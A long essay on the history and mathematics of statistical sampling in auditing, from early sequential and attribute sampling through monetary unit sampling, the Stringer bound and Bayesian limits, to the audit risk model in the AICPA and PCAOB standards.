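| 89 | 0 | 1 or 2 | 3 or more |
| 160 | 0 or 1 | 2 or 3 | 4 or more |
| 303 | 0 to 3 | 4 or 5 | 6 or more |

Bowles explained the method to accountants in Los Angeles using a stricter acceptable rate of 0.1%, for which the smallest sample is 77. A colleague asked whether a test of 77 sales out of 100,000,000 was as reliable as a test of 1,000,000. Bowles replied that bathers test the Pacific by dipping in a toe, even though they touch only a tiny share of the water.

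He was right that population size hardly affects how well a sample measures an error rate, and he conceded that a larger sample gives more assurance, other things being equal. But this doesn't help answer Carman's question. If 20 of the 100,000,000 sales are false, a random sample of 77 has about a 1 in 65,000 chance of including any of them, while a random sample of 1,000,000 has about an 18% chance. An auditor can be confident that errors are rare and still have almost no chance of finding a particular fraud.

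The four numbers were matters of judgment. For goods-received slips with a missing date, Bowles would have tolerated an error rate of 5% or 6% and rejected the records only at 15% or 20%. For signatures on company cheques, he suggested 0.001% and 1%. With the same two risks as before, an auditor using rates of 5% and 15% could accept the goods-received records after 21 error-free slips, but would need 225 error-free cheques.

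Vance tried his table on the inventory of a small maker of surgical appliances, in which the auditors had found five errors among 1,060 items. He drew three random samples. Two had no errors in the first 89 items, so he could have accepted the inventory at that point. The third had one error, and he accepted after 160 items. The true error rate was just under 0.5%, so accepting the inventory was correct, and sampling took less work than the auditors had done. But the samples missed most of the errors. Vance replied that sampling of any kind was unsuitable where a single error might be very important, and that the auditor should examine everything in such cases.

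Carman had been concerned with finding false entries, whereas Carter conceded that sequential sampling and his own method were the least advisable for detecting fraud. He did not think this mattered much, and cited a textbook that ranked fraud detection eighth among twelve reasons for an audit.

### A trial on sales records

Bowles acknowledged another limitation of sequential sampling, which is that it counts a one-cent error the same as a $100,000 error. He advised auditors to sort the records by amount and test each group separately. Vance had thought that a result stated in money would be desirable but not very practical, because human mistakes followed no simple pattern. Carter set out to show that Vance was wrong.

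Carter's trial at a fairly large manufacturer covered one step in its sales of parts, looking up prices. A year's records contained 526 items worth $7,055.82 in total (he disguised the figures). He divided the items into 12 classes by amount. He took three samples of about 20% of the items and six of about 10%, drawing from every class where he could, and compared the prices with the catalogue and a list of later revisions.

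The first 20% sample consisted of 105 items worth $2,201.32. Five prices were wrong, and the errors added up to $4.00. Under Vance's table, three errors in about a hundred items were enough for rejection. Carter instead divided $4.00 by $2,201.32 to get an error rate of 0.18% of the money, and added three standard deviations:

0.0018 + 3 × √(0.0018 × 0.9982 / 2,201.32) ≈ 0.0045

The upper limit was therefore 0.45%, well within the 1% he was prepared to allow, and he accepted the records.

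The two verdicts are compatible. Almost 5% of the prices in the sample were wrong, a poor result for the clerks who looked them up. But the mistakes came to very little money, and in all his samples Carter found none in the classes that made up about 90% of the total value. Vance's table suits a test of controls, while Carter wanted a substantive test.

However, Carter's formula is unsound because it treats the $2,201.32 as about 2,200 separate random draws. He had drawn only 105 items, and the dollars within an item are usually right or wrong together, so the limit of 0.45% is too low. One of the 10% samples contained no errors, and for that sample the formula gives an upper limit of zero, even though a few dozen correct prices can't prove that all 526 were correct. Carter thought that his finding "completely refutes" Vance, but one step in one company's billing is limited evidence for that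 conclusion.

His criticism of how auditors handled the errors they did find was better justified. He said that few of them compared the total of these errors with the total amount tested, and that they instead judged each error separately against their idea of materiality. An auditor who had found errors of 0.5% might think that a company with sales of $1,000,000 had errors of $5,000, when the true figure could be $15,000.

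### Fear of the courtroom

Auditors were slow to adopt any of this. Carter looked through published audit programmes and found that a typical test still covered one day, three days, one month or three months of sales. Montgomery's 1940 textbook based test checking on a mathematically founded assumption about representative samples, but Carter complained that Montgomery had never specified the mathematics.

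Advocates of statistical sampling often argued that it could help auditors defend their work in court. Carter imagined a lawyer asking an auditor in the witness box for an objective measure of the confidence behind his opinion. An auditor who had used traditional methods would have none to offer. Bowles also thought auditors could benefit from showing that their test was scientifically designed, because they would then have to defend only their choice of method and their reading of the results. Tucker and Lordi (1997), in *Early efforts of the U.S. public accounting profession*, report that some of the profession's leaders doubted whether traditional sampling would survive a statistician's challenge in court.

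It was not clear whether jurors would care which sampling method auditors used. When Gilbertson and Herron studied the question much later in *Audit Sampling Methods And Juror Negligence Awards*, they wrote that nobody had directly tested how the method affected verdicts or damages.

Tucker and Lordi found that accountants had also become dissatisfied with traditional sampling and could see what statistics had done for industry and other professions. Large corporations had begun to use statistical sampling in their own accounting and auditing, so an outside auditor might have a client who understood the subject better than the auditor did.

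Trueblood and Cooper (1955), in *Research and Practice in Statistical Applications to Accounting, Auditing, and Management Control*, reported on the progress of a group of accountants and statisticians in Pittsburgh who were already working on such applications, and invited criticism from the profession. The American Institute of Accountants, which became the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) in 1957, began its own research. It collected case studies, reviewed the mathematics, worked with the American Statistical Association and obtained legal opinions on whether auditors could safely use sampling. Tucker and Lordi conclude that these opinions played a key role in the profession's eventual acceptance of sampling. They also found that the national accounting firms told one another about their in-house experiments.

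### Permission without obligation, 1962 to 1966

The AICPA developed its position through four documents, which Kenneth Stringer later reviewed in *Toward Standards for Statistical Sampling* (1972). Stringer was a partner at the accounting firm Haskins & Sells, which adopted his sampling plan in 1962, according to Tucker (1994).

In February 1962 the Institute's Committee on Statistical Sampling announced its opinion that generally accepted auditing standards permitted statistical sampling. It discussed two quantities that an auditor has to choose, precision (the margin around the estimate) and reliability (the confidence level). In the example of the 59 sales, the upper limit of 5% expresses the precision and the 95% is the reliability. The committee held that auditors could use statistics to measure both but had to judge for themselves what values were good enough, as auditors who did not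 use statistics already did.

In December 1963 the Committee on Auditing Procedure, which ranked above the sampling committee, wrote that an auditor "might consider using" statistical techniques and that they provided measurements that "may not otherwise be available". Stringer took this wording as a sign that the senior committee was less enthusiastic than the sampling committee, and perhaps less knowledgeable. The measurements are in fact unavailable without probability sampling, because an auditor who picks items by judgment has no valid way to calculate sampling risk. Stringer still counted the statement as an advance because of the committee's rank.

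The sampling committee returned to the subject in July 1964 and called statistical sampling "permissive rather than mandatory". It now suggested that precision should depend on materiality, and reliability on how much assurance the auditor needed from the sample to have a reasonable basis for the opinion. An auditor with good reason to trust a client's internal controls could accept a lower reliability in the tests of amounts. The committee expressly declined to propose numbers. Stringer described a draft that did propose some in 1972.

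The last document, of August 1966, concerned sampling by clients. After McKesson & Robbins, auditors had to attend the annual stock count. Some companies now had such good inventory records that they counted only a statistical sample of the stock each year. The Committee on Auditing Procedure accepted this, provided the auditor was satisfied that the sampling plan was statistically valid, the client had applied it properly, and the resulting precision and reliability were reasonable. An auditor who chose not to use statistics in his own tests could therefore still have to judge a client's sampling plan and its results.

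The Institute never made the method compulsory. The PCAOB's current standard still allows both statistical and nonstatistical sampling and requires professional judgment for either.

### Why the profession adopted it

Tucker and Lordi attribute the adoption of statistical sampling to two causes. Statistics offered a remedy for the known faults of traditional test checks, and three men pushed the profession to adopt it: Robert Trueblood of the Pittsburgh group, Stringer, and Oscar Gellein, who gave an address on *Statistical Sampling as an Auditing Tool* (1959) at the AICPA's annual meeting. Tucker and Lordi believe adoption would have taken significantly longer without these men.

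Other scholars explain the appeal of statistical sampling by the profession's standing. Power argued in 1992 that sampling appealed to auditors because it presented their judgment as expertise. This view is also associated with a 1993 article by Carpenter and Dirsmith on sampling and the "abstraction of knowledge".

Technique alone does not easily explain the delay, since Carman published his calculation 28 years before the AICPA's first report and it requires only school algebra. A lack of leadership could explain part of it. Stringer dated his interest to an article he read in January 1954, and most of the Institute's activity came after that. But nobody can check how long adoption would have taken without him, and historians who focus on prominent people tend to conclude that those people mattered.

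The arguments about lawsuits fit the explanation based on professional standing well. Bowles recommended scientific sampling partly because it would make an auditor's work easier to defend, which is different from finding more errors. The AICPA's wording also fits, because its committees allowed auditors to cite statistics when these helped and to rely on judgment when they did not. If the profession had mainly wanted more accurate tests, it might have told its members how large a sample to take, or at least required them to calculate the risk.

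But there were also technical reasons for caution. Attribute sampling worked well for controls, but Carter's trial showed that it was much harder to reach a sound conclusion about amounts of money when a sample contained few errors or none. Stringer blamed the slow progress partly on such statistical problems and partly on the difficulty of combining a calculated risk with an auditor's other, unquantified evidence. A committee that knew about these problems and cared only about accuracy could reasonably have refused to make the method compulsory. The firms' shared experiments and the review of the mathematics also suggest that some people involved wanted a method that worked. Concern for the profession's standing probably explains the attention to courts and legal opinions better than it explains this research.

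## Monetary unit sampling, from the late 1950s

Carter found five small pricing errors in 105 items but could not use them to calculate a sound limit on the money at stake. Stringer worked on the same problem at Haskins & Sells. *Kenneth Wilson Stringer*, a short biography from the American Accounting Association, reports that the firm's executive office noticed him in 1957 and that he chaired the AICPA's sampling committee from 1960 to 1964. He was therefore developing a method for his own firm while his committee was deciding how far to recommend such methods to other firms.

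### Samples without errors

A statistician who wants to estimate the misstatement in a balance would ordinarily take the average misstatement per item in the sample, multiply it by the number of items, and add a margin for sampling error:

upper limit = N × d̄ + z × N × s / √n

Here N is the number of items in the population, n the number in the sample, d̄ the average misstatement in the sample, s the standard deviation of those misstatements, and z a constant that depends on the confidence level (1.96 for a 2.5% chance that the true figure is higher). If the sample contains no errors, both d̄ and s are zero, and so is the upper limit. Carter's formula had the same defect.

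Audit samples often contain no errors. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* reports a 1981 study by Johnson, Leitch and Neter of audits by a large accounting firm. In 55 audits of receivables, the median share of items in error was 2.4%, and in a quarter of the audits it was 0.4% or less. At 0.4%, a random sample of 100 items contains no errors about two times in three. The median for 26 inventory audits was much higher, at 15.4%. The researchers used data sets chosen for their many errors, so ordinary ledgers probably have fewer errors.

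An alternative is to ignore the recorded amounts, average the correct amounts in the sample, and multiply by the number of items in the account. This gives a margin of error even when every item is right, because the amounts vary. Stringer objected that the result depends on which correct items the auditor drew. He told a meeting of the American Statistical Association in 1963 that, for an auditor, "all samples which include no errors should result in identical evaluations".

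The margin is also far too wide. Neter and Loebbecke (1975) built test populations from real audit data and drew 600 samples of 100 items from each. Estimates made from the correct amounts alone were typically off by 18% to 36% of the total, or $1.8 million to $3.6 million on a $10 million balance. The formula based on misstatements was more precise but unreliable. In one population, where all the errors were overstatements, an interval that should have contained the true figure 95.4% of the time did so only 30% of the time when 1% of the items were wrong, and only 75% of the time when 30% were wrong.

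Frost and Tamura (1987) measured how often the true misstatement exceeds an upper limit that it should exceed only 2.5% of the time. They assumed that all errors were overstatements, most of them small and a few large:

| Items in the sample | 1% of items wrong | 4% of items wrong | 16% of items wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 65.0% | 32.4% | 14.0% |
| 100 | 48.5% | 21.6% | 9.7% |
| 400 | 21.9% | 10.1% | 5.5% |
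| 800 | 14.4% | 7.0% | 4.5% |

With 1% of items wrong and a sample of 100, the limit was too low almost half the time. Most of these failures come from samples without errors, which occur 37% of the time (0.99^100) and always give a limit of zero. In the rest, the sample contains only one or two small errors, so both the estimate and the margin are too low. These low limits make the auditor more likely to accept a misstated balance.

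### Dollars instead of invoices

Stringer developed his solution with Frederick Stephan of Princeton University. Tucker found that the work included an evaluation of earlier sampling plans and a behavioural experiment in a laboratory. Van Heerden (1961) published a similar procedure in the Netherlands, in *Steekproeven als middel van accountantscontrole* ("Samples as a means of auditing"), but American accountants were slow to hear about it.

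De Wolff and Van Heerden both changed the unit of sampling. Kriens (1962) explains in *De methoden van De Wolff en Van Heerden* that Van Heerden treated a list of N items totalling B guilders as a population of B guilders. He numbered the guilders in the order of the list and drew some of those numbers at random. Accountants working in dollars came to call this dollar-unit or monetary unit sampling.

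Suppose the garden-tools wholesaler has grown, and its customers now owe it $10 million. The auditor wants to draw 100 dollars, so the interval is $100,000. The auditor lays the dollars end to end in ledger order, picks a random starting point in the first $100,000, say dollar 41,300, and takes every hundred-thousandth dollar after it. An auditor cannot examine a single dollar, so he or she examines the customer balance that the dollar falls in. The list might begin like this:

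| Customer | Balance | Running total | Dollar drawn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $18,000 | $18,000 | |
| B | $1,200 | $19,200 | |
| C | $64,000 | $83,200 | 41,300 |
| D | $35,500 | $118,700 | |
| E | $2,700 | $121,400 | |
| F | $88,000 | $209,400 | 141,300 |
| G | $40,000 | $249,400 | 241,300 |

Customer B, the shop with the hedge trimmers, had a 1.2% chance of selection ($1,200 ÷ $100,000), and customer F had an 88% chance. The auditor always examines balances of $100,000 or more. The old rule of checking everything above a threshold also concentrated on large items, but it left the small ones completely safe. (Auditors much later tried letting a model's score, instead of the recorded amount, guide the selection.)

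Fixed intervals are convenient, but they have a weakness that Gill called very dangerous in *The sieve method as an alternative to dollar-unit sampling* (1983). If a ledger has 200 balances of $50,000 each and every second one is fictitious, an auditor using a $100,000 interval will select every second balance. Depending on the starting point, the sample will be either all fictitious or all real, so the auditor has a 50% chance of finding nothing wrong even though half the balances are fictitious.

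Real ledgers are seldom this regular, but two simple methods avoid the problem. In cell sampling, the auditor draws a new random dollar within each interval. In sieve sampling, developed by the Dutch accountant C. Rietveld, the auditor draws a random number between zero and the interval for each item on the list, and examines the item if the number is no larger than its recorded amount.

Gill showed that a 1956 theorem of Hoeffding's makes both methods safe for counting wrong dollars at the confidence levels auditors use. Misstatement spread evenly over many items is the most dangerous case, and the usual tables already allow for it. Suppose someone has put $300,000 of fictitious sales into the $10 million. If the sales are split into 250 invoices of $1,200, a sieve sample has a 4.9% chance (0.988^250) of missing them all. The chance falls to 1.6% (0.5^6) for six invoices of $50,000, and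 to zero for three of $100,000. Unlike Prytherch's purchasing thief, someone who takes a few large sums instead of many small ones is easier to catch when auditors sample dollars.

The methods also differ in how many items auditors must check. Horgan (1998), in *A Comparison of Lahiri and Sieve Sampling with Traditional MUS Methods*, simulated them on two sets of real customer balances. With a target of 100 items, sieve samples from one set contained from 74 to 125 items, while cell samples contained 96 to 100. Fixed-interval samples always matched the target size and usually gave the steadiest results. In the most favourable case, 26 dollars drawn at fixed intervals did as well as 100 drawn entirely at random.

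### From the sample to an upper limit

The auditor of the $10 million has a tolerable misstatement of $300,000. If the false dollars in the ledger add up to K intervals, a sample will contain K of them on average, and the chance that it contains none is about e^(−K). This chance falls to 5% when K is 3.00. After a sample without errors, the auditor can therefore state with 95% confidence that the misstatement is no more than

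3.00 × $100,000 = $300,000

This also gave the sample size, 3.00 × $10,000,000 ÷ $300,000 = 100. The factor 3.00 is for zero errors and comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events. The factors for one, two and three errors are 4.74, 6.30 and 7.75. The calculation is attribute sampling with dollars in place of invoices, and it gives a sensible answer for a sample without errors.

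Van Heerden covered only this case. An auditor who found a serious error had to check the whole list. According to Kriens, the usual sample was 459 guilders, which limits the risk of missing a 1% misstatement to just under 1%.

Van Heerden also tried to derive the sample size from costs. He assumed that missing an error costs as much as the error itself, and chose the sample size that minimizes the worst-case total of checking costs and expected loss. That size is roughly √(B / 2.718c), where B is the total value of the list and c is the cost of checking one item. For a list of 1 million guilders and a cost of 10 guilders per check, the formula gives a sample of 192 guilders. A 1% misstatement would go undetected 14.5% of the time, which an auditor worried about reputation or a lawsuit might well consider too often.

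Stringer's plan could also handle errors without a full check. Suppose one sampled customer has a recorded balance of $50,000 but really owes $30,000. The misstatement is $20,000, or 40% of the recorded amount. This percentage is the taint. Instead of counting the item as a whole error, which would raise the factor from 3.00 to 4.74, the auditor adds 40% of the increase:

$100,000 × [3.00 + 0.40 × (4.74 − 3.00)] = $369,600

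The limit is now about $370,000, which is above the $300,000 the auditor can tolerate. The general formula, the Stringer bound, is

upper limit = J × [λ₀ + Σ tᵢ × (λᵢ − λᵢ₋₁)], summed from i = 1 to m

where J is the interval, λᵢ the Poisson factor for i errors, m the number of errors in the sample, and t₁, t₂ and so on their taints in descending order. A second error with a taint of 25% would add 0.25 × (6.30 − 4.74) × $100,000, or $39,000.

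A $20,000 error raised the limit by almost $70,000. Of this, $40,000 is the projected error, because the sampled dollar represents an interval of $100,000 and was 40% wrong, and the rest is extra margin. An error of $200 in a balance of $500 would have had the same effect, since it has the same taint. If the client corrects the one balance, the limit falls by only $20,000 and is still too high, so the auditor has to do more work or ask the client to investigate. An auditor who had expected one such error could have planned for it with a sample of 124.

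### Why the limit is usually too high

The Stringer bound is conservative, meaning that it lies above the true misstatement more often than its stated confidence requires. One reason is that the starting figure of 3.00 counts every undetected error as a wholly false balance. Most taints are smaller than that, although receivables do contain a noticeable cluster of 100% taints, for instance when a customer has paid in full and nobody has recorded it. Another reason is that the increases between successive factors shrink (1.74, 1.56, 1.45), and the formula pairs the largest taint with the largest increase.

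Lucassen, Moors and van Batenburg (1995), in *Modifications of the Stringer-bound*, tested how much the order of the taints matters. They drew 1,500 samples in each of 23 combinations of population and sample size. The Stringer bound, with a stated confidence of 95%, was high enough to cover the true error more than 97% of the time in every case. When they put the smallest taints first, the figure dropped to 87% in the worst case, so some caution in the ordering is necessary. They preferred to rank the errors by monetary amount, which was also reliable but hardly lowered the limit. A manual at Deloitte, the successor to Stringer's firm, already recommended this method.

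Such a cautious limit makes auditors suspect acceptable balances. In one of these populations, the true misstatement was 1.18%, but the Stringer bound averaged 3.88% in samples of 150. On $10 million, the misstatement would be $118,000, below a tolerable $300,000, but the limit would be $388,000. In Horgan's simulations, the bound averaged about three to four times the true misstatement, and around seven times in the population with the fewest errors.

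Some of the trouble comes from the small sample rather than the formula. Suppose $100,000 of the $10 million is wholly false, a third of what the auditor can tolerate. A sample of 100 dollars still has a 63% chance of including at least one false dollar, which is enough to push the limit over $300,000. Duke, Neter and Leitch compared eight statistical tests in 1982 and, according to the National Academies bibliography, concluded that decisions based on 100 observations tend to carry high sampling risks. *Bounds for monetary-unit sampling in auditing* (Berger, Chiodini and Zenga, 2020) reported that the Stringer bound was still in frequent use and proposed another replacement.

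### What mathematicians proved

For decades, the evidence that the Stringer bound was safe came entirely from simulations. Gill knew of no proof in 1983, and *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* noted in 1988 that nobody had offered even an intuitive explanation of the formula. The theorem that justified cell and sieve sampling applied only to whole errors, not to taints.

Pap and van Zuijlen (1996), in *On the asymptotic behaviour of the Stringer bound*, built on work by Bickel to show that as the sample grows, the bound reaches its stated confidence if that is 50% or more, and can fall short if it is lower. Auditors want 90% or 95%, so this is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the bound is reliable for a sample of 100. In *Modified Stringer bounds* (2000), Pap and van Zuijlen reported a case in which the bound was not conservative, so it cannot be valid for every population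 at every confidence level.

They also recommended a method with a complete proof, called "my dollar right or wrong". The auditor uses a random number to decide whether the sampled dollar is one of the false ones, so a dollar from the balance with a 40% taint is false with a probability of 40%. The auditor then counts false dollars as in ordinary attribute sampling, which is valid for samples of any size. In the worked example, the limit would be $300,000 with a probability of 60% and $474,000 with a probability of 40%. The average is $369,600, the same as Stringer's limit. But two auditors with identical evidence could reach opposite verdicts because of one random number, which would be hard to defend to a client or a judge.

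Statisticians have recently found a way to avoid this. The taint of each dollar lies between 0 and 1, and Norbert Gaffke had proposed a test for the mean of such a quantity but could not prove it valid. *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (2026) reports that Vlassis and Thomas have proved his conjecture in full, and shows that the resulting interval is as narrow as possible, in several technical senses, when samples are large. To obtain an upper limit from 100 taints, one adds an imaginary taint of 100%, gives the 101 values random weights that add up to one, and finds the level that the weighted average stays below in 95% of random draws.

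With 99 correct dollars and one 40% taint, this limit is about $344,000. The Stringer bound is about $363,000 with the exact binomial factors, which are slightly smaller than the Poisson ones. The new limit is only modestly lower, but it has been proved valid for samples of any size, provided the auditor draws the dollars independently and not at fixed intervals. *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) comes with free software for the calculation.

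### Multinomial and Bayesian limits

Earlier attempts to tighten the limit made fuller use of the taints. Fienberg, Neter and Leitch (1977) sorted them into 101 classes, from 0 to 100 cents in the dollar. To calculate their multinomial bound, they considered every possible mix of these classes in the population and discarded any that had less than a 5% chance of producing a sample with no more errors than the actual one, and none of them larger. The limit is the highest misstatement among the remaining mixes. The calculation grows quickly with the number of errors, and in 1978 they could handle only seven on a large IBM computer. In simulations the bound was tighter than Stringer's and its confidence was close to 95%, though nobody had proved this.

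A Bayesian limit starts from what the auditor expected before drawing the sample. Kriens had seen the need for this in 1962. He wrote that in very many audits, a fraud of more than 1% of the total was practically out of the question from the start. An auditor who concluded from a sample that fraud was probably below 1% had learned nothing new. In his simplest formula, prior knowledge works like s additional guilders that the auditor has already checked and found correct:

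(1 − p)^(n + s) = 0.05

Here p is the upper limit on the share of false guilders after n correct ones. He added that auditors would have to use such knowledge very carefully.

Cox and Snell (1979) developed a fuller model, in which the auditor states in advance the expected error rate, the expected taint and how uncertain both are. Tsui, Matsumura and Tsui (1984) instead combined a prior with the 101 classes. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* applied these and other methods to the same hypothetical samples of 100 dollars. On a balance of $10 million, the 95% limits are:

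| Method | No errors | One taint of 25% | Taints of 25% and 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stringer | $295,000 | $338,000 | $401,000 |
| Multinomial | $295,000 | $299,000 | $315,000 |
| Moment | $295,000 | $156,000 | $239,000 |
| Cox and Snell | $118,000 | $182,000 | $248,000 |
| Tsui and colleagues | about $230,000 | $255,000 | $304,000 |

With a tolerable misstatement of $300,000 and two errors, an auditor using the Stringer, multinomial or Tsui limit would have to do more work, while one using either of the other two limits could accept the balance.

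The moment bound approximates the distribution of the total error by a standard curve. Oddly, finding an error here almost halves the limit, because the method then treats undetected errors as similar to the small one in the sample instead of as total losses. Horgan notes that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen adopted this bound in place of Stringer's. In her simulations it was lower on average than Stringer's and still had a confidence of about 98%.

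The Cox and Snell limit is so low partly because its prior assumed an average taint of 40%. Godfrey and Neter (1984) found that the limit's reliability depended on the prior, and that careful settings could make it both reliable and tighter than Stringer's for the populations they studied. A year later they raised the sample from 100 to 500 dollar units, more than auditors normally draw, and reliability still depended on the prior. An auditor whose prior is too optimistic about the accounts can therefore obtain a limit that is lower than the data support.

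Last year's audit is one source for a prior that does not rest on trust alone. *Practical Benefits of Discounting Historical Audit Samples Using Normalized Power Priors* (2026) applies power priors, a statistical technique that Ibrahim and Chen introduced in 2000, to audit samples. A power prior gives each old observation a weight of λ, between 0 and 1. For results that are either right or wrong, *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) gives the rule of adding λ times the number of old errors to the number of new errors, and doing the same for correct items.

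If last year's 100 dollars were all correct and the auditor gives them half weight, they count as 50 dollars this year. In Kriens's formula, s is then 50, and the auditor needs only 50 new correct dollars to reach the same limit of about $295,000. The auditor sets the discount by judgment. In the normalized version, which *BayesPPDSurv* (2024) describes for studies of survival times, the statistician also treats λ as unknown and gives it its own prior.

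Relying on last year's sample results makes most sense for errors with lasting causes, such as a badly trained clerk. It is riskier for fraud. If a sales manager began inventing customers in March, last year's sample contains no evidence of it, and this year's sample, with only half as many dollars selected, is less likely to include the fake sales.

### What the guarantee assumes

All these calculations assume that the misstated item can be selected. No sample drawn from the ledger can include an unrecorded sale. Monetary unit sampling also misses accounts with a balance of zero, because they have no dollars to select. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* advises examining zero balances separately.

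Understated items are on the list, but their recorded amounts are too small to give them much chance of selection. Suppose the wholesaler owes a supplier $500,000 and has recorded $5,000. With an interval of $100,000, the chance of drawing this balance is 5%, although the misstatement alone exceeds the tolerable $300,000. If the auditor does draw it, the taint is minus 9,900%, which the Stringer bound cannot account for because the formula assumes taints between 0 and 100%.

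The method therefore suits some accounts better than others. In the Johnson, Leitch and Neter data, errors in receivables were mostly overstatements, while in inventory overstatements and understatements were about equally common. Ham, Losell and Smieliauskas (1985), using another firm's audits, found that errors in purchases and in debts to suppliers tended to be understatements, which sampling by recorded amount is least likely to find.

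Like Carman's formula, monetary unit sampling depends on the auditor recognising a misstatement on seeing it. If convincing forgeries support every fictitious balance, as at McKesson & Robbins, the auditor will find no errors and still calculate an upper limit on misstatement of $300,000 with 95% confidence.

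## Sampling standards and auditors' practice, from 1972

The auditor of the wholesaler's $10 million of receivables had to draw 100 dollars because the sample was the only evidence for the balance. Auditors usually have other evidence too, such as tests of the company's controls or comparisons with last year's figures. In 1972 Stringer described a way to quantify that evidence and reduce the sample accordingly. The American sampling standard still contains a version of his calculation.

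### Stringer's table

A misstated balance reaches the published accounts only if a material error gets past the company's controls and the auditor then misses it. The chance of both happening is the product of the two chances. Stringer used X for the chance that a material error would occur without satisfactory controls. He did not know the value of X, but he thought experience showed it to be moderate.

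If the controls stop 90% of these errors, 0.10X remains. If the auditor then has a 50% chance of missing an error, the combined risk is 0.10X × 0.50, or 0.05X. An auditor who does not rely on the controls needs a 5% risk of missing an error for the same combined risk. The table gives Stringer's figures, and the last column applies them to the wholesaler's receivables, assuming a tolerable misstatement of $300,000 and no expected errors.

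| Reliance on controls | Remaining risk of material error | Allowable risk of missing it | Confidence needed | Dollars to sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.00X | 5% | 95% | 100 |
| 50% | 0.50X | 10% | 90% | 77 |
| 75% | 0.25X | 20% | 80% | 54 |
| 80% | 0.20X | 25% | 75% | 47 |
| 85% | 0.15X | 33% | 67% | 37 |
| 90% | 0.10X | 50% | 50% | 24 |

Stringer was presenting a draft that an AICPA committee was still working on. Under the draft, an auditor could place maximum reliance on a control after showing, with 95% confidence, that staff broke it no more than 5% of the time. The 59 approved sales in the earlier example would be enough. The draft ruled out complete reliance because employees get tired, make mistakes and sometimes collude, and an auditor can seldom judge how likely this is in a particular company. The committee had not yet chosen the lowest acceptable confidence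 level for tests of amounts. Some members wanted little about statistics in the main text because the method was optional, so the drafters moved that material to appendices.

The weakest step is deciding from the test of controls how much to rely on them. Fifty-nine approved sales put a limit on the rate of missing approvals, but no formula converts that limit into the share of material errors that approvals prevent, so the auditor has to judge that share. If the auditor assumes 90% and samples 24 dollars, but the controls stop only half of all material errors, the combined risk is 0.25X, five times what the auditor intended.

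Critics said that nobody can quantify such judgments precisely. Stringer called this criticism "somewhat annoying" but "completely accurate". He argued that putting numbers on some parts of the problem, subjectively if necessary, was still more rational than treating all of it subjectively when some parts could be measured. He also thought auditors could judge how far to trust a company's controls more realistically than they could pick a confidence level in the abstract.

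### Broderick's objection

The AICPA published two appendices on statistical sampling with its Statement on Auditing Procedure No. 54. Auditors and academics then discussed the subject at a University of Kansas symposium, and Stettler (1974) edited the papers as *Contemporary Auditing Problems*. John Broderick, of the accounting firm Arthur Young, accepted that it might be mathematically correct to multiply the risk that a material error has occurred by the risk that the sample misses it. But he argued that in any particular company the error either has occurred or has not, and that if it has, the auditor's chance of missing it is the risk in the sample alone.

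Suppose that auditors examine 1,000 companies without useful controls, and that 20% of them, or 200, have a material error. Samples with 95% confidence miss 10 of the 200. In another 1,000 companies, controls stop 90% of the errors, so only 20 companies have a material error. Samples with 50% confidence also miss 10.

Both groups end up with 10 wrong opinions, as Stringer intended, although the auditors catch 95% of the misstated accounts in the first group and only half in the second. An investor with a little money in every company has no reason to prefer either group, but a shareholder in one of the second group's 20 misstated companies could fairly ask why the auditor accepted a 50% chance of missing the error.

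Broderick therefore wanted a confidence level of about 90%, and never below 80%, for tests of balances, even where controls were excellent. He also wanted a margin of error no wider than half a material amount. He pointed out that if the margin equals a full material amount, a balance misstated by exactly that amount will fall inside the auditor's interval half the time, whatever the confidence level. Halving the margin at 90% confidence reduces this chance to 5%.

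Neither he nor Lawrence Vance, who responded to his paper, wanted the profession to make any single set of numbers compulsory. Vance thought companies' controls varied too much for fixed minimums, and that such minimums were "always likely to become maximums".

### The audit risk model

In 1981 the AICPA replaced the two appendices with Statement on Auditing Standards No. 39, or SAS 39. It applied to accounts for periods ending on or after 25 June 1983. The PCAOB later took over the text, with amendments, as *AU Section 350 Audit Sampling*, and then renumbered it AS 2315. An appendix to the standard extends Stringer's two risks to four:

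AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

AR is the audit risk, here the chance that a misstatement as large as the tolerable amount remains after all the auditor's work. Inherent risk (IR) is the susceptibility to such a misstatement if there were no controls. Control risk (CR) is the chance that the controls fail to prevent or detect it. AP is the chance that analytical procedures, such as comparing sales with the quantities shipped, also miss it, together with any other relevant tests. TD is the remaining risk that the auditor can allow in the detailed test, which is usually a sample. It determines the sample size:

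TD = AR / (IR × CR × AP)

In the PCAOB's example, the auditor wants an audit risk of 5% and sets inherent risk at the maximum, 100%. With a control risk of 50% and an analytical risk of 30%, TD is 0.05 / (1.0 × 0.5 × 0.3), or 33%, so the sample needs only 67% confidence. With a control risk of 10% and no useful analytical procedures, TD is 50%, as in the last row of Stringer's table. With a control risk of 30% and an analytical risk of 10%, the product is 3%, which is below the 5% target, so the auditor may not need a detailed test.

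Multiplying the risks is valid if each one is the chance of failure given that everything before it has failed. The PCAOB defines AP and TD this way, but also calls the four risks "independent". An auditor who estimates each one separately can get the combined risk badly wrong, because a misstatement that escapes one check is often more likely to escape the next.

Suppose 100 balances would be misstated without controls, and the auditor uses a control risk of 30%, an analytical risk of 50% and a TD of 33%. Under the model, 30 misstatements get past the controls, 15 get past the analytical procedures and 5 get past the sample. If 10 of the 30 are frauds by senior managers who can override the controls, explain away odd trends and supply forged invoices, all 10 go undetected. The other 20 fall to 10 and then to about 3, so roughly 13 misstatements remain instead of 5. The appendix excludes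 such cases by assuming that nonsampling risk is negligible. However, the PCAOB warns that the model is not a formula covering every factor, and says only that some auditors find it useful for planning.

### What the standards require

Auditors in many countries follow ISA 530, an international standard with a British version, ISA (UK) 530. Like AS 2315, ISA 530 requires auditors to give every item in the population a chance of selection, consider the nature and cause of any errors, and project misstatements in the sample onto the population. Neither standard prescribes a confidence level or a sample size.

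AS 2315 also covers missing documents. In a test of controls, auditors should ordinarily count an item they cannot check as a deviation. In a test of amounts, they have to look for other evidence if treating the missing items as misstated would change their conclusion. They should also ask why the documents are missing, since the reason may cast doubt on the honesty of managers or staff.

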